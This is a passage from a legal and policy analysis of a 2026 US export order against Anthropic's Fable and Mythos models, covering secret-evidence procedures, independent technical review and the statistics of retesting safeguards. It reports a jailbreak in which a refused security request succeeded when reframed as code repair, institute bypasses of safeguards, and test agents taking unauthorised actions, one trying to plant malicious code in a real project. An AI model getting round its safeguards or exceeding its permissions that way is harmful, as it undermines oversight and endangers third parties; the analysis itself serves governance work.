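The June letter, by contrast, applied until further notice. Under a 30-day limit, Anthropic would have negotiated knowing that Commerce had to justify the order by a fixed date, although the limit would not have shortened the order, which lasted 18 days. An agency can renew an order automatically, but a statute could require it to first test any repair the developer has made. A sound restriction could also lapse because the agency's testers were busy, so the limit should probably allow one short extension.

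Faster hearings help less if the court has no deadline for its decision. The D.C. Circuit heard Anthropic's case quickly, 71 days after the petition, but then took another 129 days to decide it, partly because it asked for more briefs. The Supreme Court moved faster on TikTok's challenge, which it heard on 10 January 2025 and decided a week later because the law was about to take effect. But Justice Gorsuch wrote that he could not be as certain as he would have liked in so little time. A hurried judge may also defer more to the government, particularly on technical evidence.

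Partial access would let a court or agency avoid an all-or-nothing choice. Lutnick's second letter restored access to Mythos for more than 100 vetted institutions while the dispute continued. A judge could order something similar as interim relief, or keep only a model's riskiest functions switched off. Partial access is probably the most useful option for a hosted model, because the developer can log what customers do and cut off their access again. It works less well for small customers, whom officials are unlikely to vet first. A judge also has no staff to vet customers, so the agency would have to propose the list and the judge would have to be able to question it.

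Compensation would put a developer closer to the position of Eldridge, who could at least recover his missed payments. The APA doesn't provide it. The Constitution requires the government to pay when it takes property, but courts have resisted such claims over trade restrictions. In Mitchell Arms v. United States (1993), a federal appeals court refused compensation to a company whose permits to import assault rifles the government had revoked. A statute could create a right to payment for restrictions that turn out to have had no reasonable basis. But setting the amount would require estimating what a few weeks with the leading model were worth, and officials who feared a huge bill might hesitate to act on a real danger.

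Compensation could also make interim relief harder to get. The D.C. panel treated Anthropic's losses as irreparable only because the company had no way to recover them. If Congress created a way, the government could argue that the developer should wait for compensation instead of getting interim relief. If the court agreed, the developer's customers would go without the model in the meantime and might not be compensated.

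## Secret evidence

A judge deciding whether a 1% chance of an attack is a sound estimate needs to see the evidence behind it. The agency may be willing to show that evidence to the judge but not to the developer. Courts in the United States, Britain and the EU have devised several compromises, mostly in cases about suspected terrorists, sanctions and foreign investors. These range from letting only the judge see the evidence to letting the company's own staff see it.

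### Who may see what

| Material | Who must not see it | Who usually can |
|---|---|---|
| Classified intelligence, such as an intercepted message | The public, and anyone without a security clearance and a need to know | The judge and cleared lawyers |
| Test results that would teach an attack | The public, including the model's users | The developer's security engineers |
| The developer's trade secrets, such as the design of its filters | Rivals and the public | The developer, the agency and the judge |
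| A third party's confidential report | Whoever the third party has reason to fear, which may include the developer | The developer can normally see the findings, if not the author's name |

Third-party reports vary the most in what needs to be kept secret. Amazon, as an investor in Anthropic, had little reason to hide its bypass from the company. But a small customer who reports a fault may fear losing access to the model, and an employee may fear dismissal, so an agency might have to disclose the findings without identifying the author. When the results come from a rival, the agency should instead name the source and withhold the findings from the developer's staff. For example, if Anthropic argues that other models can do the same harm, the agency might respond with tests of an unreleased OpenAI model. OpenAI would especially not want Anthropic's engineers to read the results, but outside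 lawyers could.

A single report can contain all four kinds of material. If officials classify the whole document to protect one intelligence source, they also hide the test method from the developer, which owns the model and could run the test itself. Officials would do better to decide page by page what to classify. Technical details do sometimes give away intelligence. For instance, the choice of network for a test may reveal which networks a foreign service has been probing. Officials can usually address this by editing the technical pages carefully rather than withholding all of them.

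### Evidence for the judge alone

The agency can give its evidence to the judge ex parte and in camera, meaning in private, without the developer present or informed of the contents. FASCSA, the statute behind the Pentagon exclusion that the D.C. Circuit upheld, requires this for classified material. Section 1327, printed in the U.S. Code's *Title 41—Public Contracts*, has these steps:

1. The government files with the D.C. Circuit the information that the official relied on.
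2. The supplier receives the unclassified part, except for privileged or otherwise protected material.
3. Only the court receives classified information, privileged law-enforcement files, material from foreign-intelligence surveillance and several other categories.
4. The court keeps all of this under seal, including anything it cites in its decision, and returns the record to the government when the case is over.

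The court may "in no event" release the sealed material to the supplier. That wording seems to bar release even to a supplier's lawyer with a security clearance, but it still allows an unclassified summary. The sealed categories also include anything protected "under any other provision of law", so an agency might be able to keep a rival's confidential report from the supplier altogether.

Export law has a looser rule. Under 15 CFR § 756.3, the government "may" submit classified information to a reviewing court in this way, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Judicial review of agency action*. The rule expressly creates no right to review, so it matters only to a developer that reaches court on one of the narrow grounds Congress still allows.

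The weakness of this method is that nobody can tell the judge what the report gets wrong. A careful judge can still notice when important evidence is missing. *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. United States Department of the Treasury* (Ninth Circuit, 2012) recounts a case from the 1990s in which the government had called two long-time residents of the United States a security threat. A judge read the secret evidence and found that it concerned an organisation they belonged to, with nothing about what they had done themselves. Few judges, however, would notice that a tester had used the wrong version of a model.

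A court can also decline to read the secret evidence. When TikTok challenged the law that required its Chinese owner to sell it or close it in the United States, much of the government's evidence was classified. TikTok tried to keep that evidence out of the case. As an alternative, it proposed that the court appoint a special master to reduce the unfairness, according to Lawfare. The D.C. Circuit decided the case on the public filings alone and denied the request for a special master as moot, according to a later order in *TikTok Inc. v. Merrick Garland*. The Supreme Court's decision in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) also rests only on the public record. Justice Gorsuch welcomed this and suggested that Congress or the judiciary's rules committee look for a fair way to handle classified evidence.

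TikTok lost even with the secret evidence excluded. The public record contained ample evidence about the data TikTok collected and about Chinese laws on handing data over, and the justices gave "substantial respect" to the government's judgement of what China might do. Excluding secret evidence therefore does little for a challenger if the court defers heavily to the government on the rest. It also works only when the government can make its case in public. The public version of a model test may be a single sentence, and a judge who refused to read the full report would have to either trust that sentence or strike down a restriction that the report might justify.

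### Unclassified evidence and summaries

In the D.C. Circuit, a company is entitled to the unclassified evidence against it. The rule began with a case involving two Iranian opposition groups that the State Department had designated as terrorist organisations. In 2001 the court told the department to let the groups respond to the unclassified part of its record, file their own evidence and be heard, according to a later opinion on FindLaw. Both groups did so, and that September the department announced it was keeping at least one of the designations.

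The D.C. Circuit extended the rule to a business dispute in *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014). Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese nationals, had bought four companies that were developing wind farms in Oregon. CFIUS, an interagency committee that screens foreign investment, decided that the purchase threatened national security, and the President ordered Ralls to sell. Neither let Ralls see or answer the evidence. Congress had barred judicial review of the President's decision, but the court still heard the due process claim. It held that Ralls should have received the unclassified evidence and a chance to respond. The President did not have to disclose his thinking on sensitive questions. Judge Henderson, who wrote the opinion, dissented twelve years later in Anthropic's case.

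When the case returned to the lower court, the government handed over a large amount of unclassified evidence and claimed executive privilege over parts of only two documents, according to Mondaq's *US Government Produces Unclassified Documents in Litigation Regarding CFIUS Review*. It could presumably have shared most of this from the start. But Ralls had property to protect because it had already completed its purchase, and a developer that has not yet released its model may have a weaker claim. A right to unclassified evidence also doesn't help a developer if officials classify the whole test report.

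The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, requires more. In 2004 the Treasury froze the assets of Al Haramain, an Islamic charity in Oregon, while it investigated links to terrorism. The Treasury gave no reasons for seven months, so the charity had to guess them. It correctly suspected a donation of about $150,000, which it described as humanitarian relief for Chechnya, but it also suspected the copies of the Koran it had distributed, which were not a reason even though the Treasury had asked for a copy.

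The Ninth Circuit held that the Treasury could use classified evidence without disclosing it, but had to take reasonable steps to reduce the unfairness. The Treasury could have written an unclassified summary or let a lawyer with a security clearance read the file. It argued that such measures would overwhelm it because it had designated so many people and organisations. The judges were not persuaded, partly because it had produced a three-page summary for another charity. Koppuzha (2017), in the *Albany Law Review*, contrasts the Ninth Circuit's approach with the D.C. Circuit's. A developer that can choose where to sue has a reason to prefer California, which is in the Ninth Circuit.

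Winning this point did not help Al Haramain. The court treated the violation as harmless because the charity would have lost even with a summary of the evidence or a lawyer cleared to see it, according to Export Law Blog's *Court Rules That OFAC Blocks Require Judicial Warrants*. That reasoning is risky when evidence is secret, because the judge has to guess how a party would have answered a document the party has never seen.

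EU courts give the authorities a stronger reason to disclose. The EU had frozen the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, after a United Nations committee listed him as an associate of al-Qaeda. In *Kadi II* (2013), the Court of Justice held that judges must check whether at least one of the stated reasons has a solid enough factual basis. The EU had given the court the committee's summary of reasons without supporting evidence. Kadi had answered the allegations in detail, and the court upheld the annulment of his listing.

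The General Court, which would hear a challenge to a Commission order against a model, has a procedure for such cases in Article 105 of its Rules of Procedure. It covers material that affects the security of the EU or its member states, or their international relations:

1. A party that wants to rely on secret material sends it to the court separately and explains why the other side should not see it.
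2. The court decides whether the material is relevant and really needs protection. If it doesn't, and the party still refuses to share it, the court ignores it.
3. If it does, the court weighs security against the right to a fair hearing and chooses a safeguard, such as a non-confidential summary of the essential content.
4. The party has two weeks to withdraw the material if it dislikes the court's choice.
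5. If the court can't decide the case without the undisclosed part, it may rely on it as far as strictly necessary, but must take into account that the other side could not answer it.

The last step is sensible but hard to apply, because a judge can't easily tell how much the developer's response would have changed if the court had heard it. Nobody represents the developer in the secret part of the case. Trade secrets fall under a separate rule, Article 103, and the AI Act has its own confidentiality provisions.

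A summary takes little effort to produce and protects the source well. Its main flaw is that the agency writes it, and officials who believe in their case may omit a detail without realising that it would help the developer. A judge can compare the summary with the original, but will mostly catch omissions that a non-specialist would recognise.

### Special advocates

British courts can appoint a lawyer to read evidence that the developer is not allowed to see. In 2011 the UK Supreme Court ruled that judges could not try an ordinary civil claim in secret unless a statute allowed it. Parliament then passed the Justice and Security Act 2013, which created a closed material procedure for civil cases, including challenges to ministers' decisions. The procedure covers material whose disclosure would damage national security, so it would apply to intelligence and to many methods of attack, but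 not to ordinary trade secrets.

A minister, another party or the court can start a closed procedure. A minister who applies must first have considered public interest immunity, which would keep the material out of the case altogether. The judge must find that a party would otherwise need to disclose sensitive material, and that a closed procedure would serve the fair and effective administration of justice. A government law officer then appoints a special advocate, a security-cleared barrister independent of the government. The advocate represents the excluded party's interests but is not that party's lawyer.

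The developer can talk freely to the advocate until the advocate receives the secret material. After that, the developer can still write to the advocate, but the advocate needs the court's permission to discuss the case with the developer, and the government can object. The advocate first argues that the government should disclose more, then questions witnesses and challenges the evidence that remains secret in a closed hearing. The judge may give two judgments, one of them secret.

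The restriction on communication is the best-known flaw. An advocate who finds a puzzling entry in a test log can't ask the engineer who would understand it. In 2007 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights heard evidence from special advocates and found it hard to avoid the word "Kafkaesque". Most of the special advocates told the government in 2011 that closed procedures were "inherently unfair". Sir Duncan Ouseley, a retired judge who reviewed the first years of the 2013 Act, recommended in 2022 that special advocates get better support, training and access to earlier secret judgments. Those changes would help an advocate do legal research but not interpret a test log.

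Excluding secret evidence entirely can be worse for both sides. Before the Act, neither side could use evidence covered by public interest immunity, even if it would have decided the case. Special advocates also persuade governments and judges to release material that officials had at first insisted on withholding. But governments may ask for secrecy too readily. In *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury* (2013), the UK Supreme Court read a secret judgment about an Iranian bank at the Treasury's urging, found that it made no difference, and ruled for the bank.

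American courts have no general system of special advocates. The closest equivalent is in the court that approves foreign-intelligence surveillance, where judges can appoint outside lawyers with security clearances to argue points of law or explain technology. These lawyers assist the court and do not represent the target of the surveillance. TikTok's proposed special master might have played a similar role.

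### Cleared lawyers and cleared staff

A developer's own lawyer can read secret evidence if the lawyer has a security clearance and the judge issues a protective order restricting how the lawyer may use the evidence. This is better for the developer than a special advocate, because the developer chooses the lawyer and the lawyer already knows its products. An Ohio court endorsed this method in a case about another charity, KindHearts. It held that the government must first try to declassify or summarise its evidence and, if that was impossible or insufficient, let the charity's lawyer read it.

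The procedures for handling classified evidence are slow but familiar. Under the Court of Federal Claims' *Classified information guidelines*, the court appoints a security officer, and the parties file an unclassified notice identifying each classified document and deliver the document itself to the officer or a cleared court employee. A brief that draws on a classified report is also classified, so a lawyer can't email a draft to the client.

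Criminal courts have more detailed rules. Under the Classified Information Procedures Act, a judge can hold a private hearing and must rule in writing on each item of classified information. The government has to notify the defendant beforehand, though it may describe an item only in generic terms if the defendant hasn't seen it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Classified Information Procedures Act (CIPA)*. The Act doesn't apply to civil suits, including a developer's challenge to an agency, but it could be a useful model for Congress because it makes the judge consider each item separately rather than the file as a whole.

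Officials worry about leaks, with some reason. The Ninth Circuit cites a military contract dispute in which secrets leaked after a few lawyers saw them. But government staff also disclose secrets. While handing over unclassified papers in the Al Haramain dispute, the Treasury accidentally gave the charity's lawyers a classified one. Much of a second lawsuit, *Al-Haramain Islamic Foundation, Inc. v. Bush*, concerned whether they could use it.

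A lawyer may also be unable to judge a technical report, and is not allowed to show it to the client's engineers. The remaining option is to get the engineers security clearances. Some developers already have suitable staff. The Pentagon's security agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the Northern District of California in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). A clearance makes a person eligible to see secrets, but the agency must also accept that they need to see a particular document. If a report is dangerous but not classified, a confidentiality agreement and a secure room may be enough.

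The government controls security clearances, which gives it power over the people who are supposed to challenge it. The Supreme Court's *Greene v. McElroy* describes how a military board in the 1950s warned a contractor that its clearances were in jeopardy because of doubts about one employee. The company's president vouched for the man's loyalty and said the firm had lost his outstanding services. A developer would face the same pressure if its best expert on a model lost a clearance during a lawsuit. Many AI engineers are foreign nationals and would struggle to get a clearance at all. An engineer who has read about a new attack also can't forget it when designing the next product, so the agency may want to choose people who don't train models.

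### A test report under each method

Suppose an agency bars a model that people use over the internet. According to its classified report, the model can attack a protected network. Testers built a copy of the network, gave the model an ordinary employee's password and saw it gain full control in 4 of 10 attempts. The report also contains three facts that the agency has not told the developer:

- The testers used an early version of the model, identified only by a build number, without the filters that customers get.
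- In three of the four successful attempts, a tester corrected the model's commands.
- A source abroad reported that a hostile intelligence service had opened accounts with the developer and planned to attack this type of network.

| Who sees the report | What the developer learns | What it can rebut |
|---|---|---|
| The judge alone | A secret report exists | Very little; it can file its own tests and hope they address the right point |
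| The judge, with a summary for the developer | The model took control of a copy of a protected network in 4 of 10 attempts | It can show how its filters handle such attacks and ask which version the agency tested |
| A special advocate | The same summary | The advocate can point out the testers' corrections, but may not recognise the build number |
| The developer's cleared lawyer | The same summary, unless the court allows more | The lawyer can raise the corrections and check the build number against the company's list of releases |
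| Cleared engineers, for the technical pages | The full method and the logs | They can identify both problems and repeat the test with the right version and no human help |

Without the testers' corrections, the model succeeded in only 1 of 10 attempts. An attacker could correct its commands too, so this doesn't prove the model is safe. But the agency would have to defend the ban based on how much the model helps a skilled person, rather than what it can do by itself.

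The developer can improve its chances under the weaker methods by preparing. If it gives the special advocate a list of build numbers before the advocate reads the report, the advocate will probably notice the wrong version. It could also supply standard questions, such as whether anyone helped the model and which safeguards were on, but it can't prepare for mistakes it hasn't anticipated.

None of these methods lets the developer test the foreign source's claims. But the judge can ask why the agency didn't take a milder step than a ban, such as naming the suspicious accounts and having the developer close them. The agency may have a good answer, for instance that closing them would expose the source.

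A court could combine the methods by letting engineers read the technical pages and a cleared lawyer read what the source reported, while only the judge learns who the source was. For FASCSA cases, Congress would probably have to amend § 1327 first, because the engineers and the lawyer would both be acting for the supplier.

### Whether the developer must learn the essence of the case

Any of these methods may leave the developer without some of the evidence. EU law sets a minimum. In *ZZ v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2013), Britain had refused entry to a man with French and Algerian nationality and kept most of its reasons secret. The Court of Justice held that the authorities may sometimes withhold the evidence, but must in any event tell the person the essence of the grounds. The argument for such a rule runs roughly as follows:

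1. A fair hearing must give the affected party a real chance to correct mistakes.
2. Nobody can correct a mistake in an allegation without knowing at least what the allegation is.
3. A judge or special advocate can't fully replace the party, because only the party knows some of the facts that would answer the allegation.
4. So a hearing in which the party never learns the essence of the case is unfair, however careful the judge is.
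5. The state should not impose a serious restriction without a fair hearing.
6. If the state won't disclose the essence, it must therefore do without the restriction or justify it with other evidence.

Defenders of secret hearings can agree that a party should know the allegation and still reject the conclusion. They may answer that an advocate can sometimes defeat a weak case without the party's help, as the judge who found an empty file did. Their more serious reply is that even the essence of an allegation sometimes has to stay secret. Suppose officials learn from an intelligence source that an employee of the developer is copying a model's weights for a foreign government. Telling the company even that much could warn the thief and endanger the source. A strict rule would then make officials choose between losing the source and leaving the model exposed.

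How much disclosure British judges have required has depended on what is at stake. In 2009 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that terrorism suspects under control orders, which could confine them to their homes for much of the day, must learn enough about the allegations to give their special advocates effective instructions. In *Home Office v Tariq* (2011), the UK Supreme Court refused to apply the same minimum to a discrimination claim by an immigration officer who had lost his security clearance. The Court of Appeal had applied it in 2010 to Bank Mellat, whose British business the Treasury had shut down. A developer ordered to withdraw its main model would be in a similar position to the bank, although restricting a company's product is less severe than confining a person.

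The argument for secrecy is much weaker for most claims about what a model can do. The developer has the model and can run its own tests, so an agency that tells it the model can take control of a certain kind of network reveals little of value to an enemy, but does show the developer where to look for the fault. Lutnick's June letter gave Anthropic a reason but no facts to check, which shows why the minimum disclosure has to be specific.

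The stolen weights are a harder case, though secrecy may be needed only temporarily. Once investigators have identified the employee or moved the source to safety, they can tell the company. A judge could let the restriction continue for two weeks without disclosure, then require the agency to disclose the essence of its evidence or explain in private why the danger remains.

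## Independent technical review

A developer's engineers may conclude from a test report that the testers made a mistake, and the testers will usually disagree. A judge then has to choose between two groups of specialists. Independent technical review would leave that choice to experts who answer to neither side. No independent review body covered AI models in June 2026, so nobody could order a neutral retest of the bypass that led to Fable 5's removal from the market.

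### What experts can settle

Most refusals raise three technical questions: whether the model can do the dangerous thing, whether its safeguards stop people from getting it to do so, and how much it adds to the tools those people already have. Experts can answer all three by testing, within a margin of error.

Technical reviewers can't say how much risk to accept. Suppose a panel finds that a bypass works in 2% of attempts, takes a skilled person an afternoon, and saves that person a week of work on an attack. The agency and the developer could both accept those figures, yet the agency could want to ban the model and the developer to release it, because they weigh a possible attack on a hospital differently against the loss of a tool that defenders use. Knowing how neural networks work doesn't help much with that judgment, so an official who is accountable for the decision should make it.

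To measure what a model adds, a panel has to compare it with a baseline, and choosing that baseline is partly a policy decision. If the panel uses the best model already on sale, each new model looks like a small step, but many small steps can add up to an increase that nobody would have allowed all at once. If it uses a textbook and a search engine, every model looks alarming. Officials should therefore choose the baseline before the tests start.

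Developers make similar choices when they set their own filters. Claude Opus 5 is a later model that is much worse than Mythos at exploiting flaws. Anthropic gave it the same safeguards as Fable, except that they permit some work on vulnerabilities in source code. Testing can show whether a filter blocks that work, but it can't determine whether the filter should block it.

### The evidence about the Fable bypass

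Amazon has not published its report. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* reports that a spokesman said only that governments often seek the company's advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details. Amazon's view of the bypass's severity is therefore known only through other people.

The fullest description comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and believes she is the only outside expert to have read the paper. In her company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable refused a direct request to look for security problems, but did much the same work when the researchers presented the task as ordinary repair. The researchers then took several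 manual steps to turn its output into scripts that test the repairs.

Moussouris thinks this should never have led to an export control. Defenders find, fix and test flaws every day, and in her view nobody could block the behaviour without making the model worse at defence. She is well qualified and sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department. But Anthropic chose her and gave her the paper, and she signed the open letter against the order. She says Anthropic isn't paying her, according to an article in The Atlantic that Willison (2026) quotes. She reviewed the paper but does not claim to have repeated the tests.

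Officials took a much graver view. Amazon told them that its researchers had reached parts of Mythos that threatened national security, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies called senior officials that night and the next morning. The companies could have been describing separate tests or the same one. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from a Washington security think tank, mentions reports that researchers at several companies had broken the safeguards, whereas Anthropic understood that the government had received one potential bypass. A reviewer would first have needed to establish how many distinct findings the government had received.

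Anthropic's Amodei argued to officials that the bypass was narrow, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). The company later tested that claim on other models. At least three less capable models found the same flaws: its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. All eight models it named, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the one piece of exploit code in Amazon's report. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had exposed only "routine defensive cybersecurity work".

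That conclusion is a little too reassuring. Anthropic later published a list of uses that Fable's filters should block, and it includes exploit development, which the company classes as "high-risk". A script that checks a repair often works by trying to trigger the flaw, so Moussouris's test script and Anthropic's exploit demonstration could be the same code. But by Anthropic's own rules, the filter probably let through something it should have blocked. Anthropic's comparison with other models is still good evidence that the result gave attackers little. Anyone with Amazon's examples could check it, since the other models are on sale.

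The officials had a stronger argument than one based on the flaws in the report. Because Fable and Mythos share the same weights, only the safeguards keep Fable users from using Mythos's capabilities. At launch, Anthropic had said that Mythos had the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world. An official told Axios that the administration did not consider other models a threat because they fell short of Mythos. On this view, the fact that a weaker model could find the flaws Amazon used matters much less than whether the same trick would also work for tasks that only Mythos can do.

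Neither side published a test of that. Amazon used known and planted flaws, which let the tester check the answers but may be much easier than the unknown flaws in well-defended software that an attacker wants. A reviewer could have applied the technique to a set of harder tasks and compared the results for Fable with the bypass, Fable without it, Mythos, and the best rival model. Anthropic would have been right about the danger if bypassed Fable had performed like Opus 4.8, and the officials would have been right if it had performed like Mythos.

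The UK AI Security Institute had tested the safeguards separately. According to CNAS, Anthropic reported in Fable's system card, the safety report it published with the model, that the institute had broken them within hours for single exchanges and within days for longer, multi-step tasks. That looks more serious than Amazon's trick, though much depends on what the institute could get the model to do. The result need not contradict Anthropic's claim that nobody had found a universal bypass, one that works across a wide range of tasks. News Anyway relays a claim that the head of the institute's testing team reported "substantial progress" toward one shortly before the order. The two statements could both be true, since the team could have made progress without finding a universal bypass. The News Anyway article is a weak source, however, because it wrongly reports that Fable was back on sale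 in mid-June.

Accounts of the basic facts changed as people repeated them. Homeland Security News Wire says Amazon's researchers pointed Fable at websites, while both Moussouris and Anthropic say they gave it code. Probing someone's live website would be closer to an attack than repairing a file would be.

### What testing came before the order ended

CAISI apparently did some retesting before Commerce lifted the order, since Anthropic reported CAISI's praise for the old and new safeguards that same day. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* quotes Lutnick as writing that his department had worked with the company for two weeks "to analyze and approve Fable 5". Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* also reports that CAISI reviewed the safeguards before the order was lifted, though it may be relying on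 Anthropic's account.

CAISI does not appear to have published its own account, so the number of attempts, the attacks and the results are unknown. Lutnick relied on Anthropic's promises about future conduct and gave no test result in the passages of his letter that Reuters quoted, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*.

CAISI reportedly praised the old safeguards, which is awkward for Commerce because they were in place when it issued the order. But the praise doesn't show that the order was baseless, because safeguards can be very strong in general and still have one flaw, and Anthropic did repair the flaw at issue.

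### Three existing technical appeal bodies

Regulators in other fields already let specialists re-examine technical decisions. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses Atomic Safety and Licensing Boards for disputes over reactors and nuclear waste. Companies can appeal the European Chemicals Agency's (ECHA) decisions on chemical safety data to its Board of Appeal. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can send a scientific dispute about a drug or medical device to a panel of outside experts.

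| | Nuclear licensing board | ECHA Board of Appeal | FDA dispute panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | One expert in running hearings, two usually with technical expertise | A chair, a technical member and a legal member | Outside scientists and doctors; industry and consumer representatives have no vote |
| Can it substitute its own decision? | Yes, but the Commission can reverse it | Yes, or it can send the case back | No, it only makes recommendations |
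| Independence | The Commission appoints the members; its staff argue as a party and may not lobby them privately | Five-year terms, renewable once; members can't hold another post at the agency | The FDA chooses the members and decides what to do with their advice |
| Time in one case | About eight years from application to approval | At least 16 months | FDA approval about two months after the panel met |

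The nuclear case concerned a plan by the company Private Fuel Storage to keep spent reactor fuel in Utah, under a route that F-16 fighters flew to a training range. The Commission had decided that a crash was worth guarding against if its probability exceeded one in a million per year. In 2003 the licensing board estimated the probability at about four in a million, and the company lost on that point. The company then submitted an analysis of how a crash would affect the storage casks. In 2005 the board found, by two votes to one, that a crash that released radiation was less likely than one in a million, and the Commission then approved the licence.

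The Commission chose the threshold, and the board did the arithmetic and heard both sides' engineers. An AI review needs roughly this division of labour. Eight years would be far too long for an AI model, but nuclear law also has a faster procedure. A licensee that receives an immediately effective order can ask a board to set it aside for lack of adequate evidence, and under the Commission's long-standing rules the staff have five days to reply. President Trump told the Commission in 2025 to streamline its hearings, so the details may change. Under a similar rule for AI, Anthropic could have filed on 13 June and had an answer from Commerce by 18 June.

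The board of appeal at the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) has the agency's own powers and can annul its decisions. In 2013, after Honeywell appealed, the board annulled an order to test the company's refrigerant for car air conditioners on rabbits for 90 days. An appeal also suspends the agency's decision automatically. ECHA mostly orders companies to produce data, so a suspension usually does little more than delay the data. The European Commission decides whether to ban a chemical, and no one can appeal that decision to the board. Automatic suspension would be much more dangerous if it put an AI model back on sale while someone was using it to attack hospitals.

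In a 2019 case about the antibacterial chemical triclosan, the EU's General Court held that the board looks for errors the company has alleged, though it examines the science more closely than a court would. The board does not repeat ECHA's whole assessment. The same scope seems sensible for AI, because a panel that started afresh would need months.

A company in a dispute with the FDA can ask for an outside panel, and the agency can refuse if it gives reasons. In 2001 a panel sided with Lifecore Biomedical against FDA reviewers who had doubted the company's gel for preventing scar tissue after surgery. The FDA approved the gel that November, but it came off the market in 2003 after reports of pain and other complications. The case shows that independent experts aren't always right, though one case doesn't show that dispute panels are too lenient.

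### Who could review a restriction on AI

CAISI has the most obvious qualifications, since it can work with classified material and already tests frontier models before release. But it would have been a poor judge of the June order. It belongs to the department that issued the order, and Kessler's testimony suggests it may have helped make the decision. It might also have had to admit that the government's own tests before launch had missed something.

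Taxpayers fund CAISI, but developers help with its work. In June, Anthropic promised to give the government "a significant compute allocation" and to place its own technical staff alongside the evaluators. This help is useful for finding faults before release, but in a dispute between the government and a developer, CAISI would depend on the government for its staff and on the developer for computing power.

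CNAS proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) run a permanent process for reported bypasses. The agencies would reproduce the attack and its variants, try it on other companies' models, grade its severity and coordinate what to tell the public. CNAS says the findings would inform the government's decisions but not determine them. The process would have answered most of the factual questions in June. But the NSA's director also decides which models fall under the government's voluntary framework, and CNAS gives developers no right to demand a test or contest the grade. The process would therefore be better at helping officials avoid mistakes than at helping developers correct them.

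UK AISI is further removed from the American government, and the British government funds it. No one has shown that it took part in the June decision, although News Anyway repeats speculation that the institute's remarks contributed to the decision. However, its access to models is not guaranteed. The institute describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary, and Anthropic later kept a new model out of the institute's pre-release testing, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. The American government could also block its access. The institute's British staff are foreign persons under US export law, so Anthropic would have needed a licence under the June order to let them retest Fable.

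Reviewers of dangerous models need a secure test environment as much as they need independence. eWeek reports that AI agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs of UK AISI's own tests, and that 17 of those actions involved Mythos 5. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project, but a person rejected the code. UK AISI had deliberately turned on internet access and turned off the developer's cyber safeguards. By October, it had changed the security of its test environment and said that work remained.

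Private auditors have usually had no part in the government's decision, but the developer normally hires them and can hire someone else next time, which gives them a reason to please it. The six companies that promised audits under September's White House accord will also hire their own auditors, who will check internal controls but not necessarily whether a particular bypass works. An accreditation body could check auditors' skills and bar them from selling other services to the companies they audit, but they would still have a reason to please their clients.

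Changing who pays auditors seems to help. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan randomly assigned pollution auditors to factories, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. They reported in 2013 that these auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit than auditors hired by the factories. The same arrangement would suit AI auditors, although measuring smoke is easier than testing an AI model and the experiment changed several things at once. Developers could pay a fee into a fund, and an official with no role in restrictions could assign the auditor.

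On present evidence, no single candidate would make a good reviewer of an American order. A three-person panel like those used in nuclear regulation could combine CAISI's secure machines, technical members from private testing organisations and universities, and a chair who knows how to run a hearing. Its members could not come from the group that advised on the order. Finding them might be hard, because few people can test these models and many of those people have worked for a developer or for CAISI.

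### A retest in numbers

If an agency's testers try a bypass ten times and it works three times, the measured rate is 30%, but with so few attempts, chance could put that figure far from the true rate. If the true rate were 7%, three or more successes would still occur in roughly one in 40 sets of ten attempts. If it were 65%, three or fewer would occur about as often. The usual 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 7% to 65%. With 18 successes in 60 attempts, the measured rate is again 30%, but the interval narrows to about 19% to 43%.

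The developer then adds a filter, and the bypass fails in all ten new attempts. This is weak evidence that the filter works. If it had no effect, there would still be about a 10% chance that all three successes in the combined 20 attempts fell in the first ten. Ten failures in a row are also consistent with a true success rate as high as 26%.

The developer has a much stronger case after 300 failures in a row. If *p* is the chance that one attempt succeeds, the chance of 300 independent failures is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. That equals 5% when *p* is just under 1%, so the developer can claim with 95% confidence that the true success rate is below 1%. Anthropic did not say how many attempts it used to get its figure of over 99% for the new filter. About 300 attempts with no success would support that figure with 95% confidence, and the 99.9% that CyberScoop printed would require about 3,000.

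The result covers only the attacks that the testers tried. CNAS reports that Anthropic's testers had spent more than 1,700 hours on 198,000 attempts against an earlier defence without finding a universal bypass. By the same arithmetic, the success rate would be below about one in 66,000. In February 2026, a month after those results, the UK institute published an automated way of finding universal bypasses in the best-defended systems. The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, but this method learns from near misses. In April the institute found a universal bypass for GPT-5.5 in six hours.

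The 300 attempts also have to differ enough to count as separate trials. If the model gives almost the same answer each time, sending it one request 300 times is closer to a single trial.

Officials can't judge how likely an attacker is to succeed from the success rate per attempt alone, because attackers can try again. At 1% per attempt, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. Good monitoring may make a filter adequate even if it looks poor on its own. If the developer detects the attempts and closes the account after five, the chance falls to about 5%, at least until the attacker opens another account.

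Now suppose the law allows the model back if the bypass works in less than 1% of attempts, and a neutral tester makes 300.

| Successes in 300 attempts | What this establishes with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | The true rate is below 1% |
| 1 to 6 | Neither side has proved its case |
| 7 or more | The true rate is above 1% |

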